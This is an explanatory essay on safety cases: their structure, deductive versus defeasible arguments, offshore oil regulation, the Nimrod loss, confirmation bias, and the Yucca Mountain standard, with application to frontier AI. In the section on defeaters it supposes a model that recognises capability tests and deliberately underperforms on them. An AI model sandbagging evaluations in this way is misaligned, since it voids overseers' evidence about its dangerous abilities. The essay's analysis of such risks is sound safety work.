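# Accepting fallible safety cases for AI systems and comparing rival cases

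## What a safety case is and how it can be wrong

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or senior manager reads it to decide whether the activity may go ahead. The practice is common in nuclear power, rail, aviation, offshore oil and defence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists disasters that led to it, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Until then, companies in such industries had mostly assured safety by following fixed rules of product design, which critics said did not push them to examine the safety of their own systems. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case"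 when the argument may concern another property, such as security or reliability.

Developers need an argument because testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of airliners, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing must happen no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50 per cent. Testing to the airliner standard would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Certifiers also rely on what they know about the design and the checks that engineers made during development, and somebody has to explain how all this evidence together shows that the aircraft is safe.

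### The parts of a safety case, with an example

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The top-level claim states what "safe enough" means for this system. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and explains why they together establish it. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and expert reports. The scope specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

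Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. The idea of a safety case reached this field in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues wrote about it as academics, Geoffrey Irving took it up for the British government's AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since February 2025), and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind showed interest. Several developers had by then published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that set out the precautions required for different levels of dangerous ability in a model. A safety case applies to one model, and in it the developer has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the model meets them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute, says that nobody yet knew how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full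 and correct safety cases were not yet possible. It also lists how to word a top-level claim as an open problem.

A small example, adapted from the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, shows how the parts fit together. A developer wants to offer a new model to anyone with a free online account.

- Top-level claim: offering the model in this way does not pose unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" means a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
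- First sub-claim: any model that stays below a stated set of capability limits keeps the risk under that figure. The evidence is a report on a consultation with named experts, who set the limits, for instance on how much help a model can give with a biological weapon.
- Second sub-claim: this model stays below all the limits, and will still do so after a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around it. The evidence is a report on capability tests, a second report by outsiders who tried to draw dangerous help out of the model, and a forecast of later gains.

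The case covers access through the developer's own servers until the year's allowance for improvement is used up, after which the developer must write a new one. This is called an inability argument, because it treats the model as safe on the grounds that it lacks the ability to do the harm. The original sketch was an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be good enough even for the next generation of models. For much more capable systems, it expected developers to argue that their safeguards are effective or that the system would not use its abilities to cause catastrophe.

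Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows claims as "goals", which "strategies" link to lower goals and eventually to evidence, with context attached at the side. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) shows much the same tree with plainer names for its nodes, and adds a written justification for each step.

### Deductive and defeasible arguments

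In a deductive argument, the premises guarantee the conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock gave a practical test, which is that nobody can rationally deny the conclusion without also denying a premise. The top step of the example passes this test because if models below the limits are safe enough, and this model is below the limits, then it is safe enough. Anyone who disputes that conclusion has to dispute one of the two sub-claims.

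The step from the test report to the second sub-claim is of another sort. It is defeasible, which means that it gives good reason for its conclusion and yet new information could overturn it. In Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*|

Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to think that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they have to give up that conclusion, although every earlier observation stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes this kind of reasoning from deduction by what happens when premises are added. Deductive consequence is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does any larger set that contains it. Defeasible consequence is nonmonotonic, so a conclusion that follows from some premises may no longer follow when others are added. Safety engineers usually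 call defeasible steps "inductive".

A defeater is information that overturns a defeasible argument, and Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. Suppose that a month after the release, a university group connects the model to laboratory-planning software, and the model then leads an untrained person through a task above the biological limit. The developer must give up the second sub-claim, even though every score in the test report is as accurate as before. The top-level claim has lost its support, but nobody has shown it to be false, because the model might still be safe enough for a reason the developer never gave. When a sub-claim turns out false, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark the claim above it "unsupported", since marking it false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

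An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. *Justification and Defeat* gives the example of an object that looks red. Once an observer learns that red lamps are shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason to believe it is red, although it may be. In the AI example, suppose researchers find that the model can recognise a capability test and deliberately does badly on it. Nobody has observed the model exceeding a limit, but its low scores are no longer evidence that it can't, because we would expect them either way.

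Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, have a way of putting this in figures. Evidence *e* should discriminate between a claim *c* and its negation, and one measure of how well it does so is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not-*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not-*c*)).

If a harmless model would get low scores with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.05, the measure is 0.9. If a dangerous model would hide its ability, and so also get low scores with probability 0.95, the measure falls to zero. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements of high, medium and low over numbers. But the arithmetic shows why an undercutting defeater can be as damaging as a rebutting one, even though nothing alarming has happened.

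A defeater can itself be challenged. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump. One defeater was that users might modify the pump so that it no longer matched its design document, but tests showed that the pump was tamper-proof. Another was that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the developer's list. This defeater was correct, and the developer had to add a new claim to the argument. Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the claim a defeater affects and every claim above it count as unsupported until the team has dealt with the defeater.

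A defeater can also be knowingly left in place. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a residual doubt and allow it only if the risk of being wrong about it is below a threshold of concern. Small doubts also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that ten questions left to a human reviewer because software tools cannot settle them might be tolerable, but a hundred might not be.

### Where the doubt belongs

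Everyone in this literature agrees that a safety case does not prove a system safe, but they dispute where in the argument to account for possible error.

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, wanted to confine all the doubt in a safety case to its lowest claims. Assessors weigh the evidence for each of these claims and treat the claim as settled if the weight passes a threshold. Every step above that must be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims together prove the claim above them. Rushby's first reason was that large cases are too big to take in whole, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. If the sub-claims support the claim above without proving it, the step has a gap. If the gap is trivial, the author could have called the step deductive; if something elsewhere in the case fills it, reviewers can't judge the step by itself. The second reason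 was that nobody can measure the gap. Some missing premise would make the step deductive, and an author who knew that premise should have added it. An author who doesn't know it can't estimate how large the gap is.

This second reason is weaker than it seems, because an engineer who doesn't know which premise is missing may still know from the record of similar systems how often one was missing. The point about reviewing step by step is harder to answer.

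By 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby were asking for steps "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In 2024 they held that any step that isn't deductive must contain gaps or errors that could hide a safety flaw, and that an author who cannot avoid such a step must acknowledge the doubt. Their test for the whole case is indefeasibility, which requires assessors to be confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. In the AI example, the first sub-claim rests on an unstated premise that the experts' limits cover every route by which a model could kill 1,000 people. Bloomfield and Rushby would make this premise a separate "side-claim" and ask for evidence of it.

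Hawkins, of the University of York, takes the more usual view that safety arguments are mostly inductive. This view follows Stephen Toulmin's account of argument from the 1950s, in which a "warrant" links data to the claim they support, a qualifier records how strong the support is, and rebuttals list the circumstances in which the claim would fail. To remedy weak cases, Hawkins proposes a better process, in which developers look for challenges to their own argument at every level as they build it. If a challenge concerns whether a document or test can be trusted, they attach a separate "confidence argument" at that point. Rushby had objected that an earlier version of these confidence arguments made cases easier to read but gave no way to tell how much confidence they added.

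The two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Rushby grants that the argument as a whole is inductive, because its evidence is. Both camps would worry about whether the pump's list of hazards is complete. Hawkins answers with a confidence argument and a system for reporting new hazards found in use, while Bloomfield and Rushby would make completeness a side-claim and demand evidence for it. The deductive style adds a fixed place to look for the doubt, but its drawbacks are less clear. Rushby conceded that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to construct and called for experiments. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon questioned whether a related project, writing such arguments in formal logic, would improve them at all, and feared that fewer people would be able to read them.

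Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their 2024 paper mainly about systems such as flight controls, and they say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. Developers of frontier AI models do not have that understanding. They can still make every step of a safety case deductive, as the example shows, by choosing strong enough premises. Nearly all the doubt is then about whether those premises are true, and a tidy diagram does not show that anyone has reduced it.

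### True, adequate, accepted

Three claims are easy to confuse. "The model is safe enough" is a claim about the world, and its truth does not depend on what anyone has written. "The safety case is adequate" is a judgement about an argument, given the evidence available at a certain date. "The regulator has accepted the safety case" describes a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

Whether a safety claim is true, whether the case for it is adequate, and whether the case is accepted are separate questions. A harmless model may have a careless case. A careful case may support a false claim, as European ornithologists' evidence once supported the claim that all swans are white. A bad case may be accepted. The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case that an official review later found to be full of errors. A regulator may also reject an adequate case for a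 true claim if the system's benefits are too small to justify even a slight risk.

Soundness, in the logician's sense, would close the gap between adequacy and truth. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true, so the conclusion of a sound deductive argument is always true. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for soundness, but they add that fallible people cannot know that the premises are true and can only try to reach a belief in them that no credible doubt would change. A reviewer who signs a case off as sound is therefore reporting a well-founded belief. Acceptance goes beyond belief because it permits something to happen. Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe three roles that fit this division. The developer makes the claim, the reviewer judges the case, and the decision-maker decides whether to accept it. In some industries the regulator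 both judges the case and decides whether to accept it, which makes it easier to confuse the judgment with the decision.

### Three kinds of rivalry between cases

People who ask which of two safety cases is better may have quite different situations in mind.

In one kind of comparison, a safety case is set against a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the same system is not safe enough or that its safety case fails. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems, recommend writing a counter-case to find doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) pointed out that a counter-case needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer network while the defender has to cover them all. They also noted a drawback: a wholly independent team may build an argument so different in structure that its objections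 don't apply to the original. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, the opponents don't have to prove the system dangerous. The regulator has to decide whether any of their objections survives. Formal rules exist for this, and the regulator can do it without scoring the two documents against each other.

Two cases can also support the same claim about the same system. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and also that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. Both arguments can be good, and if one fails the other may still stand, so there is often no need to choose. Comparison matters when effort is limited. The American guidelines for aircraft software set 62 assurance objectives at one level of risk and only 26 at the next level down. Rushby thought the longer argument was clearly stronger, even if both were sound, and suggested that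 an argument's strength is related to how well it withstands challenge. Numerical scores are a poor guide to strength. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's first method of scoring confidence, deleting a branch of the evidence raised the score until someone corrected the rest of the argument, and in August 2025 they stopped recommending the method for general use.

In the remaining situation, decision-makers must choose one of several options, each with its own safety case. A government may have several possible sites for a nuclear waste store, or a developer may have to decide between two models. If all the cases are adequate, the decision-makers still need a ranking criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding which case is better. "Better" can mean that the argument is more convincing or that the expected level of safety is higher. These two meanings can favor different options, because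 the option with the most convincing case may simply be the one that people have studied longest, while a less studied one is in fact safer. The rule has to be fixed in advance because decision-makers who have already seen the results can choose whichever rule favors the option they prefer.

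## British oil platforms and the Nimrod aircraft

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British sector of the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990. His central recommendations were that operators develop effective systems for managing safety, write a safety case for each installation, and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Barrell (1992) describes how the government carried out these recommendations. In April 1991 a new Offshore Safety Division began work under the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. Until then the Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety, although it was also responsible for promoting oil production.

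The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* explained that running an installation without an HSE-approved safety case would be an offence after November 1995. Platforms already in production therefore carried on for about three years while their operators wrote the cases and HSE read them. New versions came out in 2005 and 2015, but the basic arrangement has stayed the same.

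### What acceptance means offshore

Under HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in March 2006, assessors decide "if a case for safety has been made". An installation may not operate until HSE accepts its case. In accepting a case, HSE judges what the operator has demonstrated. This is weaker than finding that the platform is safe, and weaker still than proving it. American regulators had to put this difference into legal language for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste store.

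Some of the document's 36 principles concern management. The operator must show that its management system is good enough to keep the installation within the law, and a case that omits basics such as staff training, control of contractors or incident investigation is unlikely to pass. Most of the other principles concern major accidents. The operator must use a systematic method to find every reasonably foreseeable hazard that could cause one, even if the accident would affect only a few people. It must evaluate the risk from each hazard and explain how it has allowed for uncertainty. It then considers further precautions, analyses how much safety each would add, judges which are reasonably practicable, and explains how it is implementing those. The case must also cover emergency response and describe how the operator consulted the workforce's safety representatives.

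HSE can accept a safety case that relies on work not yet done, because the operator must show either that it has taken measures to control the major risks or that it will take them. The 2005 regulations dropped a specific requirement for quantitative risk assessment, in which engineers estimate the probabilities of accidents, and left the amount each installation needs to judgement.

Under HSE's procedure, an assessor who finds a problem writes it up as an "assessment issue", the operator replies formally, and the assessor can reject an inadequate reply. HSE has a separate procedure for differences of professional judgement, so it evidently expects competent people to disagree about some cases. An assessment issue is much the same as a defeater. Assessors can raise one without a rival case from somebody else, and they do not have to decide whether one platform's case is better than another's.

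Acceptance leaves the legal duties with the operator or owner, whom *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) call the "duty holder". The duty holder must update the case whenever knowledge or operating conditions change, and submit material changes to the regulator. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, it must also review the whole case at least every five years and send in a summary, to give everyone some confidence that the case is still "fundamentally sound". A revision for a material change does not restart the five-year period, so the duty holder cannot postpone the full review by making piecemeal changes. Since 2015 HSE has shared the regulator's role with the government's offshore environmental regulator, but HSE's *Safety Cases* lists the same assessment principles as still in use.

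It is harder to establish whether all this has made platforms safer. In the foreword to the 2006 principles, Taf Powell, then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote that incident numbers had fallen and gave the 1992 regulations a significant part of the credit. But Powell's division ran the system, and safety might have improved after Piper Alpha under other rules. The fall in incidents is consistent with safety cases working, but it does little to distinguish their effect from that of other changes offshore.

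### As low as reasonably practicable

Every accepted platform still has some risk of a fatal fire. HSE can accept that risk because British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The classic interpretation comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed by a fall of rock. The court weighed the risk against the cost, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the cost, time and trouble are far greater than the reduction in risk.

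An invented example shows how the test differs from an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a type of fire that would kill ten people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new fire wall would halve that chance over the platform's remaining 20 years, preventing 0.01 deaths on average (10 deaths × 1/20,000 a year × 20 years). If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the wall is worth £20,000. If the wall costs £60,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to build it, since a cost of three times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If it costs £4 million, the cost is 200 times the benefit. The operator may then leave the wall out, and the regulator may accept a known 1 in 10,000 chance of the fire each year. The law sets no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so someone has to judge that too.

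The 2005 regulations no longer required the safety case itself to demonstrate that major accident risks were ALARP. Instead, it had to demonstrate compliance with health and safety law. HSE said the change did not lower the standard, because that law already contains the "reasonably practicable" test.

ALARP requires the operator to compare the platform with slightly safer versions of it, even though the decision looks like a yes-or-no one. The operator does not compare it with anyone else's platform, so two platforms may both pass although one is several times as dangerous, perhaps because its age and cramped decks make every improvement expensive. On its own, the test would even allow a very large risk if nothing affordable could reduce it. British military aviation therefore requires a risk to be tolerable as well as ALARP.

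The test also depends on a rough estimate of how large the harm would be. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which applies British safety engineering to frontier AI, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way round this. But it is hard to see how ALARP could help unless people first agree to treat the harm as very large but finite. If the harm really were infinite, no precaution that made it less likely could be grossly disproportionate, however expensive, and nobody could ever accept the system.

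It also works only on hazards that the operator has identified and assessed. An operator can't weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk of a fire that nobody has properly assessed, which was the problem with the Nimrod.

### The Nimrod safety case

By September 2006, the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, had been in service for more than 30 years and had a completed safety case. On 2 September, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that carried air at about 400 degrees through the bottom of the fuselage, in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

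Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which covers three decades of the aircraft's history. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence project team that managed the Nimrod wrote the last phase and was also the customer for BAE's work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Work on the safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

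BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Many of the open hazards carried only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire around the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. BAE acknowledged "a number of failings" in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised, in *Statement in response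 to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The complaint about H73 depends little on hindsight, because BAE's own documents recorded the hazard as unresolved before the fatal fire. The hazard was also plausible and easy to notice, since the bay contained both fuel and very hot pipes. In the terms used for safety arguments, H73 was a defeater that BAE had identified and recorded but not answered, and no one with authority had decided to accept the risk.

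The Nimrod and the platform without a fire wall both still had a fire risk after their safety cases were accepted. They differed most clearly in how well that risk was understood. The platform's operator had estimated the risk and the cost of reducing it, and HSE could examine that reasoning before it agreed. The Nimrod's project team accepted the safety case without knowing how much of the analysis was missing, so it had not made an informed decision to accept the risk.

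The review traced much of the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption led the people working on the safety case to treat it largely as paperwork, since someone who already believes an aircraft is safe tends to see an open hazard as an unfinished administrative task.

The assumption had some basis, because thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety. But, as with airliners, a clean record is weak evidence against rare failures, and the Nimrod's record was also a poor guide to how safe the aircraft was in 2005. By then the airframe was older and harder to maintain, the ministry kept extending the aircraft's retirement date, and crews had been flying it heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The record was not entirely clean either. There had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which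 people came to regard as normal because none had led to disaster, even though the leaks showed how often fuel escaped near the hot pipes.

The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have pointed out flaws in the safety case, but they did not help to write it and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found the same habits in other military safety cases. Consultants who had never seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring the effects of age. Auditors then checked that the authors had followed the correct process, but not whether the argument was sound.

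The safety case was one of seven steps by which Haddon-Cave explained the loss of the Nimrod. Most of the seven concerned design, maintenance, money and the pace of operations, and the pipes and leaks were there long before anyone began a safety case. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* therefore oversimplifies when it reports that the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave called the safety case the best opportunity to identify the fatal risk. Missing an opportunity does not in itself make an aircraft more dangerous, but Haddon-Cave also held that such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. If so, the Nimrod would have been safer with no safety case than with this one, but that is difficult to show, since nobody knows what else the people involved would have done with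 the time.

In April 2010 the ministry created an outside regulator like HSE, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). An independent regulator has the power to refuse a bad safety case, but its staff still need the time, skill and inclination to look for what is wrong with it. The railways had an outside regulator and still showed many of the same faults. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had brought safety cases to the North Sea, also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Witnesses at the inquiry complained that rail companies hired consultants to write their safety cases, mainly to comply with the regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, said the vital question of whether the safety case itself was adequate was "seldom asked".

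### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one believes and to give too little weight to evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safety cases invite it. Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion and has to find support for it. Engineers who look for ways a system could hurt people may find quite different things. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares safety cases with other ways of certifying a system, which differ in how the decision is made and what evidence they require. Hawkins lists confirmation bias first among Leveson's criticisms and notes that they echo what Haddon-Cave found.

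The same bias could affect the people who read the case. In The System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarized Leveson's worry that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people who present the evidence when it should act as their adversary.

A reader may not be able to correct for an author's bias. Suppose an unsafe design has an even chance of passing each of ten independent checks. An author who believes in the design runs all ten, finds some reason to regard the failures as flawed tests, and writes up five that it passed. A reviewer who assumes there were only five checks will calculate that an unsafe design had about a 3 per cent chance of passing them all, and will be impressed. In fact, an unsafe design has about a 62 per cent chance of passing at least five checks out of ten. Every result in the document is genuine, so the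 reviewer could not discover the problem by studying it. The reviewer would need to find out what else the author tried, which requires access to more than the safety case.

In defence of safety cases, Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, asked Rae why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it does not affect the "DERs" of civil aerospace. These are engineers, often on a manufacturer's own staff, whom the American aviation regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. A post in another thread, The System Safety Mailing List's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors who work with safety cases approach those arguments no differently and show no systematic bias. The post does find a bias in an international standard for safety-related software, which lets developers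 reuse old software as "proven in use" on what the post considers weak documentation. This resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

These replies give some reason to doubt that safety cases are uniquely bad, but much less reason to think that bias is rare. Aircraft certifiers might be biased too. An experienced colleague's impression that assessors are unbiased is not a measurement, and biased assessors would probably also think well of their own judgement.

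Tim Kelly of the University of York, who had done much to develop GSN diagrams, conceded more. His 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave recommends, describes seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, written to excuse a finished design because changing it would cost too much. Another is a shortage of people skilled at challenging arguments rather than writing them. Kelly also warned that large coloured diagrams dazzle both their makers and their readers. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and added that a chart whose top box states that the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kelly sees these as faults of practice, to be cured by training and employing better critics. Britain's regulators have taken this up. *MASSC Issue 3*, the MAA's manual for military air safety cases, covers the Nimrod and Kelly's traps, and *Safety cases*,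 the ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, has an appendix on them.

A warning in a manual may do little to counter a bias that people do not notice in themselves. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research as showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask a regulator to accept only unbiased cases, and the regulator has to assume that the author was biased and look for what they left out.

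The most candid defence of safety cases is *Safety Cases*, by Kelly's York colleagues Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. They reject some of the criticism as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection, and they describe the evidence that safety cases are worth having as poor. The main study of whether safety cases work, by Rinehart, relied on earlier literature and interviews. They consider published accounts of big projects that used safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes. Practitioners are often positive about safety cases, but that could mean only that writing one makes engineers feel they have done something valuable.

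Researchers could test Leveson's charge directly by planting known flaws in a set of safety cases, giving the cases to reviewers working under different instructions, and counting how many flaws each group found. One group might have to decide whether each case was acceptable, and another to explain how the system could cause an accident. If the second group found many more flaws, the form of the question would matter as much as Leveson supposes. Habli and colleagues list obstacles to rigorous research in this field, including a lack of public safety cases, controlled studies and money. They also doubt that a few variables can capture how safety work succeeds, because so much depends on the type of system and the organisation building it. They want researchers to compare rival explanations of how safety cases affect an engineering project, including explanations on which the cases do harm,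 rather than ask only whether they have any effect.

They also point out that nobody has good evidence on most safety activities, so the lack of it does not count specially against safety cases. They want critics and defenders to ask whether a regime of safety cases does better than alternatives such as detailed technical standards, and under what conditions. That is reasonable, but it is little help to a regulator who must decide on a safety case this month. With no data on how many flaws reviewers miss, that regulator has reason to be cautious about any case that only one kind of reader has reviewed.

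### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended that the ministry call them "risk cases", to make clear that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety. The idea came partly from defenders of safety cases. John McDermid and Kelly had told Haddon-Cave that since no system is absolutely safe, people writing safety cases should argue that the risks are under control and point out where further work is needed. They thought it counter-productive to reconstruct, for an old aircraft, the safety case that somebody should have written when it was new.

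Besides the new name, Haddon-Cave proposed that each type of aircraft have a single risk case for its whole life, owned by the regulator, and a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write the risk case instead of sending the work out to industry, and people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major part in it. The document would be short and easy to understand. His new definition of a risk case was "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

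In December 2009 the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, as Haddon-Cave (2009) acknowledged in a statement that day. It rejected the other four, including the proposal to rename the safety case. MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records that a change would cause confusion, because people across defence and civilian industry already used and understood the term "safety case", and that the ministry believed it could achieve what Haddon-Cave intended without a new name.

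The ministry accepted most of the substance of the review's proposals. It adopted the new definition for military aircraft but kept the old term, and it agreed that front-line crews should help write the cases. It disagreed with the review about who should own them. Once an aircraft was in service, its safety case would belong to the senior officers responsible for operating it, called duty holders as they are offshore. Manufacturers would still supply the first version, covering the design, and the MAA would audit the cases but not own them. This was probably an improvement, because a regulator that owns a safety case has to judge its own work. The Nimrod project team had already shown what can go wrong when the body that accepts a case has also written part of it.

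The rules were in place by 2012, when the MAA External Audit Panel reported on progress, but it was less clear how much practice had changed. Crews were increasingly involved, though the panel thought it might still need to be clearer who owned a case at each stage. The panel did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter, although excessive length was one of Haddon-Cave's main complaints.

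The name probably would not have cured confirmation bias anyway. Someone who sets out to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks are ALARP still starts with a favourable conclusion and looks for support. The proposal was more promising where it brought in people with different knowledge and a personal interest in finding faults, above all the crews who would be on board.

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues used the term in a different sense, suggesting that regulators of AI review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is true of what Haddon-Cave called a risk case, but it has little bearing on the newer idea. His risk case was an improved safety case, still written by those responsible for the aircraft.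 A risk case that argues against a safety case is a counter-case. The ministry's 2009 decision did not concern counter-cases, which outside reviewers have since begun to write about AI systems.

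## Yucca Mountain: a legal standard short of proof

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in the Nevada desert, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, where the United States government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of nuclear waste, most of it spent fuel from power stations. The waste would sit in metal containers, covered by shields to keep off dripping water, in tunnels about 1,000 feet below the surface and 1,000 feet above the water table. Over thousands of years the containers would fail, and groundwater could then carry radioactive material to wells south of the mountain. Some of that material decays very slowly. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of over two million years, and iodine-129 has a half-life of 17 million years.

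An oil platform operator can learn from accidents on other platforms and correct its safety case every few years, but nobody has that kind of experience with a waste repository. Regulators had to judge how Yucca Mountain would behave over as long as a million years, while recorded history covers about 5,000. The safety case therefore rested on the Department of Energy's Total System Performance Assessment, a computer model of the mountain, the containers, the climate and the groundwater.

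Congress divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Energy would choose the site and design and run the repository. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set the radiation limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also licenses reactors, would decide whether to allow construction. The department at first had three candidate sites, but in 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain. The United States therefore didn't have to rank finished safety cases for rival sites, as Switzerland later did.

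### Dose limits for a million years

In 2001 the EPA set a limit of 15 millirems of radiation a year, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. The limit applied for 10,000 years after burial. The department had to calculate and publish the highest dose for later periods, but no limit applied to it.

Nevada challenged the 10,000-year cut-off in court. A 1992 law required the EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and in 1995 an Academy committee had found no scientific basis for such a cut-off. The committee thought scientists could assess most of the geology for about a million years, and that the greatest risk might not come until tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. The EPA replied that although models could produce figures for such distant times, the figures were not reliable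 enough to regulate by.

In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the cut-off. It ruled that the EPA had rejected the Academy's findings outright when the law required the agency to build on them. The judges did not decide whether anyone can trust a million-year forecast. They said the case might have gone differently if the EPA had started from the time of peak dose and then adjusted for policy reasons, and that the agency could ask Congress to change the law. The million-year period therefore reflects the wording of a statute as much as confidence in the model.

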